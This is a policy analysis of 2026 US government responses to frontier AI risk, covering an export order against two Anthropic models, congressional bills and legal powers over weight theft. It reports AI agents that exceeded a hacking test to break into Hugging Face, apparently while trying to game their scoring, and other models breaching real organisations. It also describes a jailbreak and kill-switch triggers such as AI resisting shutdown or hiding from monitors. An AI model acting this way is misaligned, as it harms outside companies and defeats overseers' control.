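The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, which Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes its main sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for non-compliance. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire,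 Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's commentary, the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply.

An individual is a foreign person if they are neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The order therefore covered an engineer on a work visa in Anthropic's own offices as well as a customer in Paris. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and left its other models running. The company had filed confidentially to go public only weeks earlier, when its latest valuation exceeded $900 billion.

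### How an is-informed letter works

The Export Administration Regulations set out which civilian goods, software and technical information need a licence to be exported. Usually an exporter finds its product on a published control list and checks the rules for the destination. But BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs the regulations, can also notify one company in writing that a particular export now needs a licence. Lawyers call this notice an is-informed letter, because the company must comply once BIS has informed it.

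Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letters are private, and broader public restrictions often follow them.

An is-informed letter takes effect without public notice or comment because it applies an existing regulatory power to one exporter and does not create a new rule for an industry. BIS also does not have to explain its decision to the company's customers. They learned of the June order from Anthropic, and Bloomberg published the letter four days later. Lutnick's order had no end date, whereas a TSA security directive lapses after 90 days unless an oversight board ratifies it.

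Press accounts differ on whether the letter gave a reason. Bloomberg reported that Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters reported that he cited a risk of the models reaching military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). Both accounts could be true if Lutnick named the type of risk that the regulation covers and left out the facts behind it. Anthropic said the letter contained no specific details of the concern.

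### The legal basis

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the most complete account of the law behind the order. Commerce based the letter on two provisions. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. The second, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS send an is-informed letter when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

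Neither provision fits the order neatly. Section 4817 also sets out an interagency and public notice process for identifying emerging technologies. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026) is a letter of 18 June in which four House members from both parties asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, what entitled the department to skip it. Commerce may therefore have been able to issue the order so quickly only by skipping a step that the statute requires.

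Section 744.22 is about particular countries, but the order covered every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown found no precedent for that. Commerce could have answered that Chinese users often hide where they are, as the middlemen in the distillation campaigns did, so a ban on a few countries would be easy to evade. It did not make that argument publicly.

The biggest legal problem is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The regulations cover "deemed exports", in which releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is treated as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable 5 customer sends a prompt and gets back an answer, without seeing the model's weights, architecture or code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS took the view that remote access to cloud software, without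 a transfer of technology or source code, is not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its supporters thought the existing law was insufficient.

One of the two serious arguments for Commerce is that giving customers access to a model amounts to releasing the technology, because they can extract the model's abilities through distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with an analogy from software. A skilled person can sometimes recover source code from a finished program, but the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chatbot's answers a controlled release.

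The other argument is that some of the model's answers are themselves controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, thinks this arguably covers outputs such as those that would enable a cyberattack. This argument is better because a user plainly receives the output. But it would justify controlling only the dangerous answers, and Lutnick's order controlled the whole model, including harmless uses such as help with spreadsheets. To defend a ban that broad, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's classifiers could not separate the dangerous answers from the rest.

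In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the export attorney Loveless made the government's case more generally. Export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, she wrote, and they exist to govern technology with both civilian and military uses, such as frontier models. That is a good reason for Congress to cover remote access, but it does not show that Congress has already done so.

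On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, apparently before any court had ruled on that question. The critics had the stronger legal argument about customers' access, but Commerce could use the same power again without having won that argument in court.

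### The bargain that ended the order

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday 15 June, and the two sides talked almost every day. Meanwhile, the company trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the government, examined the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, CAISI agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong.

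Lutnick then relaxed the order in two steps.

| Date of letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for any foreign person | Licence needed for any foreign person |
| 26 June | No licence needed for listed partners, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own | Licence still needed |
| 30 June | No licence needed | No licence needed |

Commerce restored Mythos first, even though it had fewer safeguards, because the department could choose who received it. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the 26 June letter listed the approved organisations in an annex. Commerce did not clear Fable 5, which anyone could sign up to use, until 30 June. Anthropic restored public access the next day, after an 18-day suspension.

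In his 30 June letter, Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed in return to proactively detect and address security risks associated with the models, work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report any malicious activity (quoted in The Straits Times, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*).

Anthropic says it promised to give designated officials early access to any model that significantly advances capabilities relevant to national security, so that they can test the model and its safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to share information about serious jailbreaks quickly, set aside staff and computing power for joint research, and help develop a security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers, though that standard would be voluntary.

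No law or published rule requires these promises, so they are not a mandate. But they are firmer than an ordinary company pledge, because Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if Anthropic broke them or circumstances changed. Spencer Fane pointed out that Lutnick set no criteria for bringing it back and offered no hearing or appeal, and that the specific terms remained undisclosed.

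On 2 June, ten days before the export order, President Trump signed an executive order on AI that set up a voluntary review of new models and disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Yet when Lutnick announced the end of the export order, he said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). *Decision on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models* (Kahn, 2026) had already argued on 16 June that the United States now had a licensing regime for frontier AI and did not want to admit it.

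Other developers seem to have adjusted too. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. The government had requested this but issued no public order. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

### The dispute over the danger

Supporters of the order thought the government had responded quickly to a serious danger. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. Anthropic itself says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5 runs on the same weights, so only its safeguards keep those abilities from the public. If officials thought the safeguards had failed, stopping access first and investigating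 afterwards was defensible.

The evidence about this jailbreak mostly favours Anthropic. When the company gave the same tasks to other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and its own less capable Opus 4.8, they found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also produce the one exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but the government published nothing to contradict it, and CAISI reportedly praised the safeguards.

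These tests suggest that Amazon's technique gave users nothing they could not get elsewhere, but a worse jailbreak might still exist. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said that no developer could currently make a model immune to jailbreaks and that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Officials who had only just heard about Amazon's technique may not have known how narrow it was.

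More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking for an end to the restrictions. The number soon passed 120, according to PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos*. Their support is weaker evidence about the jailbreak than it looks, because Luta Security, whose people signed, acknowledged that colleagues across the industry had not read the research paper behind the order. The signatories were better placed to judge the harm to defenders, who had been using these models to find flaws before attackers did. The order also cut off Mythos 5, whose vetted users did not need a jailbreak.

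Critics also objected to the use of export controls. Reddie argued that these exist to regulate goods, software and technical information crossing borders, while a frontier model stays on American servers and only access to its abilities goes abroad. In his view, officials were moving from controlling things, such as weights and chips, to controlling who may use them and for what. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted Congress to set up a transparent process based on technical facts.

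Some suspected a political motive. In February the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop the company. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. This doesn't prove a political motive, since Amazon had reported only Fable 5, but the suspicion is hard to dispel because the government issued the order in a private letter and published no reasons.

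### The same power after a weight theft

The June order was much faster than precedents in industries outside aviation. It came three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and took effect the same evening it was issued, while the TSA took 20 days after the Colonial shutdown to announce its first pipeline directive. Officials acted on one company's private report, without any visible public harm, which makes it less likely that a quiet weight theft would bring no response. A cloud provider that found signs of a theft could alert federal officials, as Amazon did.

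The order controlled who could use the models and required almost nothing of the people guarding the weights. Anthropic complied by switching off a service, and could leave the weights on the same servers with the same protections. Neither Lutnick nor Anthropic has made public any promise about weight security. The closest is the planned industry standard, which would be voluntary. The order was binding and skipped the usual rulemaking, but it was not a security requirement like those the NRC imposed on reactors in 2002.

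The order did restrict access to the weights in one respect, by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the models. A government worried about spies might repeat the ban after a theft, since RAND's experts considered insiders a serious danger. But nationality is a crude indicator of disloyalty, and Rozenshtein warned that such a ban could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the Mythos 5 restriction after two weeks.

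Export control law would fit model weights better than it fitted online access. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the technology itself, and Harvard Law Review agrees that giving a foreign person access to them is probably a release. An is-informed letter could therefore stop a developer from placing copies in foreign data centres, which would reduce the number of places where thieves could try to steal them.

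The order could do little about a copy already stolen, because a licence requirement works only on companies that intend to obey it. Shutting down the developer's service would not affect that copy, and neither would the new classifier, the main technical result of the June bargain.

Commerce could still use the threat of a shutdown to make a developer protect its weights better. It obtained several promises from Anthropic in 18 days, and after a theft it could refuse to lift an order until the developer had isolated its weights from outside networks or limited which staff could copy them. But in June, Anthropic could fix the reported weakness by training a classifier within two weeks, and CAISI already knew how to test it. Rebuilding a company's security against foreign intelligence services would take far longer, and Commerce would need its own standard for when the work was good enough.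 A letter to one developer also would not bind its competitors, whose weights may be just as exposed.

Using the power this way could also discourage developers from reporting thefts. A developer that discovers a theft may be the only party, besides those involved, that knows about it. After June, its executives would have to consider that if they told the government, they might lose their best product for weeks, with no hearing and no published test for getting it back.

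## The 2026 break-ins by AI agents and Washington's voluntary accord

The June export order showed that the government could restrict a leading AI model within hours. A month later, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision) running on OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems, a more serious event than the jailbreak behind the June order. Members of Congress introduced bills, and six chief executives signed a pledge at the White House. But as of early December 2026, the federal government does not appear to have imposed any binding security rule on AI developers in response.

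### Agents that attacked other companies

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download, was attacked between 11 and 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI had been testing its agents' hacking ability, and the agents went beyond the test. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and it called the incident "unprecedented", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

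METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed were isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to work out how the test scored them.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models, too, had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. It disclosed a fourth incident in September.

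In these cases the developer's own systems broke into other companies, whereas in a weight theft the developer is the victim. Some protections would help with both. Strict limits on outgoing connections, for example, make it harder for an agent to reach another company and for a thief to copy weights out. But a rule written in response to the July attack would naturally focus on controlling agents, and could fail to address theft by insiders and foreign intelligence services.

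### A voluntary review, an accord and a task force

The administration's main policy on frontier models predates these disclosures. Executive Order 14409, which set up the voluntary review of new models on 2 June, told the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified method of measuring models' hacking ability and to define which models it would cover. According to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026), the order also called for a clearinghouse to coordinate efforts to find and fix software flaws. Representative Josh Gottheimer, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee that oversees the NSA, welcomed the order but objected that its "purely voluntary nature lacks real teeth" (*Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order*, 2026).

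The administration had a framework under the order by August but did not publish it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it calls for developers to protect their weights.

An official confirmed on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, had opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) predicts that the FTC will compel testimony from executives and the production of documents. Axios reported that the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the disclosure could not have prompted it. An investigation can end in penalties for past conduct, but it does not set security requirements for an industry.

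On 29 September, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (Trump prefers that term, and the same day he ordered the executive branch to use it in place of "artificial intelligence".) Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises the single page. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

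- Monitoring of models during training and use, partly to stop them hacking or gaining access to systems they should not reach.
- An internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports of both.

The first of these responds directly to the summer's incidents. None deals specifically with a person copying a model's weights, although an auditor might notice weak protections while checking the rest.

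The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". The text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law "over time". President Biden obtained similar voluntary promises from AI companies in 2023, when models were much less capable.

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. A standard required by law would probably carry less of that risk, which gives the companies one reason to prefer legislation.

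Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. It first met in late October. Baker Botts says the force's job is to consider whether existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable for wrongdoing. Those laws mostly apply after someone has suffered harm, so a developer whose weights a foreign intelligence service quietly copied might never face a claim under them.

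### What the bills would do

Much of the legislation before Congress predates public knowledge of the July attack. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had circulated a draft federal framework for AI by early June. The draft of the AI Kill Switch Act is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Sponsors introduced that bill and the FRONTIER Act on 23 July. As with the grid's reliability law, a crisis drew attention to existing proposals.

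#### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced with four others, comes closest to a federal rule on weight security. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply to developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years and had more than $50 million in revenue.

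Those developers would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they secure private weights against unauthorised copying or alteration. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the plans, and outside auditors would check compliance every year. Developers would have to report any theft of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised access to them, as a "critical safety incident". Violating these duties would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day. Because the penalty would also apply to developers that failed to report a theft, it would partly offset the reluctance to report that the June order may have created.

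The security duties would still take effect slowly. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements, with public notice and comment, and developers would have a year from the law's enactment to publish their plans.

The bill's emergency power would work faster. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan says the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day for each violation.

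It is uncertain whether a weight theft would meet the test for such an order. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model would have to contribute in a particular way, such as by helping to make a biological or cyber weapon or by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. Because the definition includes storage, officials could argue that badly guarded weights count. But they would have to link the theft to a future disaster, which would be easier if the thief were a terrorist group than a rival government that wanted the model for its own research.

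Like the June order, a suspension would not affect a stolen copy. The bill's requirement that each order state the conditions for lifting it may be more useful for security, because the Secretary could presumably make better protection of the weights one of those conditions. Commerce bargained in a similar way with Anthropic in June, but under the bill the order would have an end date and the conditions would be in writing.

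The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce might still send a private licensing letter by citing a different ground, such as the risk of foreign military use, as it did in June. The courts would probably have to decide whether that was a way around the law.

#### The AI Kill Switch Act

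The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), from Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems. It would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from an AI system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through CISA, could order a company to limit or shut down a system after a "covered incident". The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force during the review. Violating an order could bring a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

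The definition of a covered incident would not include the theft of model weights by a spy or employee. It includes an AI system that resists shutdown, hides its actions from monitors, causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage through unintended conduct, or escapes its operator's control. A system that gained unauthorised access to its own weights would count.

The definition may not cover the July attack either. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were being tested when they attacked Hugging Face. The sponsors could answer that a test is no longer controlled once the agents reach a real company, and the bill does define red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment. But it doesn't define "other structured testing", and a company facing a shutdown order would have a strong incentive to rely on that gap.

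#### The other two proposals

The American AI Security Act, which Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced on 18 September, would make developers give the NSA full access to powerful models before release. The NSA would assess whether the models could be used for cyberattacks or to make chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to Mills. A pre-release review would seem to miss models a company keeps to itself, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

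Senate Republican leader John Thune, Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar discussed a "duty of care" under which the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send in government auditors. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) says negotiators also considered letting the government block unsafe models, with companies able to challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters could not determine what steps would count as reasonable, so it is unclear whether a developer at or just below level 3 of RAND's scale would be breaking the law.

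| Proposal | When the government could step in | Would a theft of weights by people count? |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Imminent catastrophic risk | The developer must report it; a suspension order needs a link to a catastrophe |
| AI Kill Switch Act | After specified failures of an AI system | No |
| American AI Security Act | Before a powerful model's release | Apparently not |
| Senate draft | When a developer cannot show reasonable care | Possibly, if "harm" includes theft |

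### The bills after the November elections

None of these proposals had become law by early December. The House referred the FRONTIER Act to two committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed no further step as of early September. The House had only the week of 14 September left before a break until after the elections. Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation couldn't be rushed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). In the Senate, negotiators might not introduce a bill before the elections, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* on the morning of the White House accord.

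Democrats then won both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. Bills that have not passed lapse when the old Congress ends in January, so sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

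Politico, as summarised by Lau and colleagues, reports that Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted her changes. The July version would stop states from adding their own transparency, audit and incident-reporting rules for frontier models. Her new version would override only weaker state laws and add requirements about AI systems that help build their successors. The Senate negotiators had also considered blocking some state laws. Overriding the states was part of what made a federal law attractive to Republicans, so the rewrite may lose Trahan some of the votes she needs.

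Democrats alone cannot pass a law over Trump's veto. If every seat is filled and every member votes, an override takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so on the current count Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Even without a veto, most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate.

There is some Republican interest. Cruz said he hoped the parties could find common ground next year on "addressing catastrophic risk", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. He opposed a proposal by some Democrats to move the subject from his committee to a new one, and several incoming House committee leaders reportedly have the same objection to a special AI panel. Disputes over who writes a bill could take up months of the new Congress.

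House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which intends to respond rapidly to AI incidents by assessing their causes and advising Congress. It could explain a weight theft to lawmakers quickly, but it has no power to give companies orders.

### The dispute over binding rules

Trump argues that the government already has the powers it needs to regulate and prosecute technology companies. On 14 September he called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought rules that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". Reuters took his remarks to mean that he would not sign a bill with new rules.

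He was responding to a call for slower development from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which OpenAI's Sam Altman and others in the industry supported. OpenAI had gone further. It published a proposal for a federal framework in June, and on 9 September it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported.

Ferguson, the FTC chairman, gave a different reason for caution, warning that companies might use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors, which he called a "moat". The concern is reasonable, because a company with thousands of staff can absorb the cost of audits and paperwork more easily than a new one. The bills partly address it by setting high thresholds. A start-up that has spent less than $1 billion on AI would be exempt from the FRONTIER Act's audits, but it would still have to publish safety information and report incidents if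 it trained a large enough model.

Trump thinks strong rules would ruin the leading companies, while Ferguson thinks rules might entrench them. Both could be right about different rules, and a bill could avoid much of both problems by covering only a few large developers and requiring only security measures they could realistically carry out.

Advocacy groups share Ferguson's distrust of the companies but draw the opposite conclusion. On 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation published a letter to senators whose signatories included Consumer Reports and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (ARI, 2026). The signatories wanted the government, rather than the companies, to set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" standards. They argued that voluntary transparency reveals only what companies allow, and that the companies had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models.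 They also wanted federal law to set minimum standards that states could exceed.

The summer's incidents support the advocates on one point, that a system relying on developers to notice and report problems would work less well for a quiet theft of weights, where there may be no outside victim to raise the alarm. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their incidents, but Hugging Face announced the attack on it before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, and Anthropic's breaches went back to April.

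Trump's claim about existing law is harder to judge. The June export order shows that officials can stretch an old power when they want to. But export rules have little to do with the July attack, which was a break-in at another company during an internal test. No agency had a clear power to tell OpenAI how to contain its agents, as the TSA could give orders to pipeline companies. Even with such a power, an agency might not have used it under a president who dismissed the danger and praised self-policing.

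Publicity was not the main obstacle, since AI shares fell worldwide on 14 September after the industry's leaders called for a slowdown, and the subject weighed heavily in a national election. The Metcalf attack drew much less attention but still led to a standard, because FERC already had the authority and was willing to act. The AI incidents also caused the public no loss like the fuel shortage of 2021. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that even industry leaders who wanted governments to supervise AI had not settled how much oversight they would accept, which made quick agreement on the details less likely.

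### The warning about encryption

On 2 December 2026, officials announced previously unknown weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects data today. AI companies had found them in their own research and privately told the government. The NSA, CISA and the White House's cyber office said jointly that the weaknesses affected some systems in current use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

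The same day, the NSA urged the operators of the government's most sensitive military and classified networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. It told them to find and remove several methods that the government has not approved, some of them widely used to secure websites. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, operators should also isolate and monitor any system they cannot fix at once. Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others issued a statement supporting the change.

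Outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the discoveries are. A US official quoted in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal story, said the NSA's warning concerned a different finding from the highly theoretical one Anthropic had published that week. The official declined to name the companies involved. Filippo Valsorda, a software developer who works on cryptography, said such a statement from the NSA was "not business as usual". Joseph Hall, an executive at a company that sells quantum-resistant encryption, thought the government was not issuing a dire warning.

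The agencies' tone was urgent, but they gave only advice, and reports of the announcement describe no binding order. CISA could order federal civilian agencies to follow the advice, as it did after the SolarWinds breach, but it could not order AI developers to do so.

The advice was also addressed to people who use encryption, and it did not require the companies that found the weaknesses to protect what they know. Starting with users makes sense, because others may find the same weaknesses and upgrades take years. CBS News also notes that intelligence agencies already collect encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. But a file describing a new way to break a code could be much smaller than a model's weights, and therefore much easier to steal unnoticed. A thief who stole the weights instead might be able to use the model to find the method again.

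## Legal powers and duties that would apply after a weight theft

None of the bills in Congress had become law by early December 2026, so officials responding to a weight theft would have to start with existing laws. The law firm Slaughter and May's October briefing, *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), confirms that no single federal law governs the development or use of AI.

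The law is clearest about the thief, because stealing trade secrets is a federal crime. Mint's *AI national security threat* describes two recent cases. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. In October the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom prosecutors accuse of hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. Such prosecutions may deter insiders, but they impose no duty on the employer, and a foreign intelligence officer who stays abroad has little to fear from them.

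Seven other federal powers could put pressure on the developer. Congress wrote most of them for other purposes.

### Export controls on weights

The federal government came closest to a general rule on weight security in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, when the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS) published what is usually called the diffusion rule. The rule mainly limited how many advanced chips each country could buy, but it also added the weights of the most powerful closed models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to the export control list. Sending these weights abroad would have required a licence, with broad exceptions for companies based in the United States and 18 close allies. Data centre operators that wanted standing approval to import large numbers of chips had to meet security standards, including protections for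 any controlled weights they stored.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. On 13 May, the US Bureau of Industry and Security announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The bureau argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The rule's security conditions therefore never took effect in practice. Even if they had, a developer that kept all its weights in American data centres would have had no new duty to protect them.

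After a theft, Commerce could control weights again within a day by sending an is-informed letter to one developer, or within days by issuing an interim rule, as it did for rented chips in November 2026. The most useful power would be setting conditions on export licences. Giving a foreign employee access to weights is probably an export, so a developer with foreign engineers would need licences for them. As a condition of those licences, BIS could require the developer to limit who can open the files and to record every access. That would amount to a security duty, but a developer could avoid it by storing its weights in the United States and giving access only to citizens and permanent residents.

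The company would have limited grounds to challenge Commerce's decisions in court. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts those decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally makes agencies take public comments and lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. The company could still argue that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the 2018 act or violated the Constitution.

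Export controls would do less if the thief posted the stolen weights online. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that controls can then work only at the right chokepoints.

### Emergency economic powers

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the president block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. President Obama declared one over malicious cyber activity in April 2015, and later presidents have renewed it, so a theft by hackers would not require a new declaration. Under Obama's order, as amended, the Treasury can freeze the assets of foreigners who steal trade secrets by hacking, or who knowingly use secrets stolen that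 way. A foreign company that ran stolen weights could face sanctions as soon as officials had evidence against it.

An executive order about hacking might not cover an insider who left with a copy of the weights on a drive, but the president could sign a new order in a day. Just Security published a proposal for a new sanctions order against Chinese companies that distil American models. The proposal would also use Commerce's Entity List and two government lists of companies tied to the Chinese military.

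A company on one of these lists can sue, and courts sometimes block a listing when the evidence is weak. In 2021, a federal judge blocked the Pentagon from listing the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi as a military company. Officials who suspected a company of holding stolen weights might struggle to prove it without revealing how they knew.

IEEPA is much less suited to making an American developer improve its security, because model weights on the developer's own servers are not obviously foreign property. In the closest precedent, Trump used IEEPA in January 2021 to order the Commerce Department to require American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. Commerce did not propose a rule until January 2024. The rule would have bound American companies, but only in their dealings with foreigners.

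The act also exempts information and informational materials, a category Congress created to protect the exchange of books, films and similar works. Two federal judges relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked restrictions on TikTok. A company accused of dealing in stolen weights might argue that a file of numbers is also information, though courts would probably be less willing to protect stolen property than users' videos.

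### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders when national defence requires it. It also lets him offer loans and purchase commitments, and demand information about the industries that defence relies on. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* notes that Congress has widened the law's scope to include natural hazards, terrorist attacks and other emergencies.

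In October 2023, President Biden's order on AI used the government's power to demand information from companies. It required developers of the largest models to report who held the weights and what physical and cyber protections were in place. Companies began reporting about three months later. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed making the reports quarterly, but Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office.

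A new presidential order could require those reports again soon after a theft. Officials would then learn how well the other developers guard their weights, which would help them write any rules that followed. The reports alone would not improve any developer's security.

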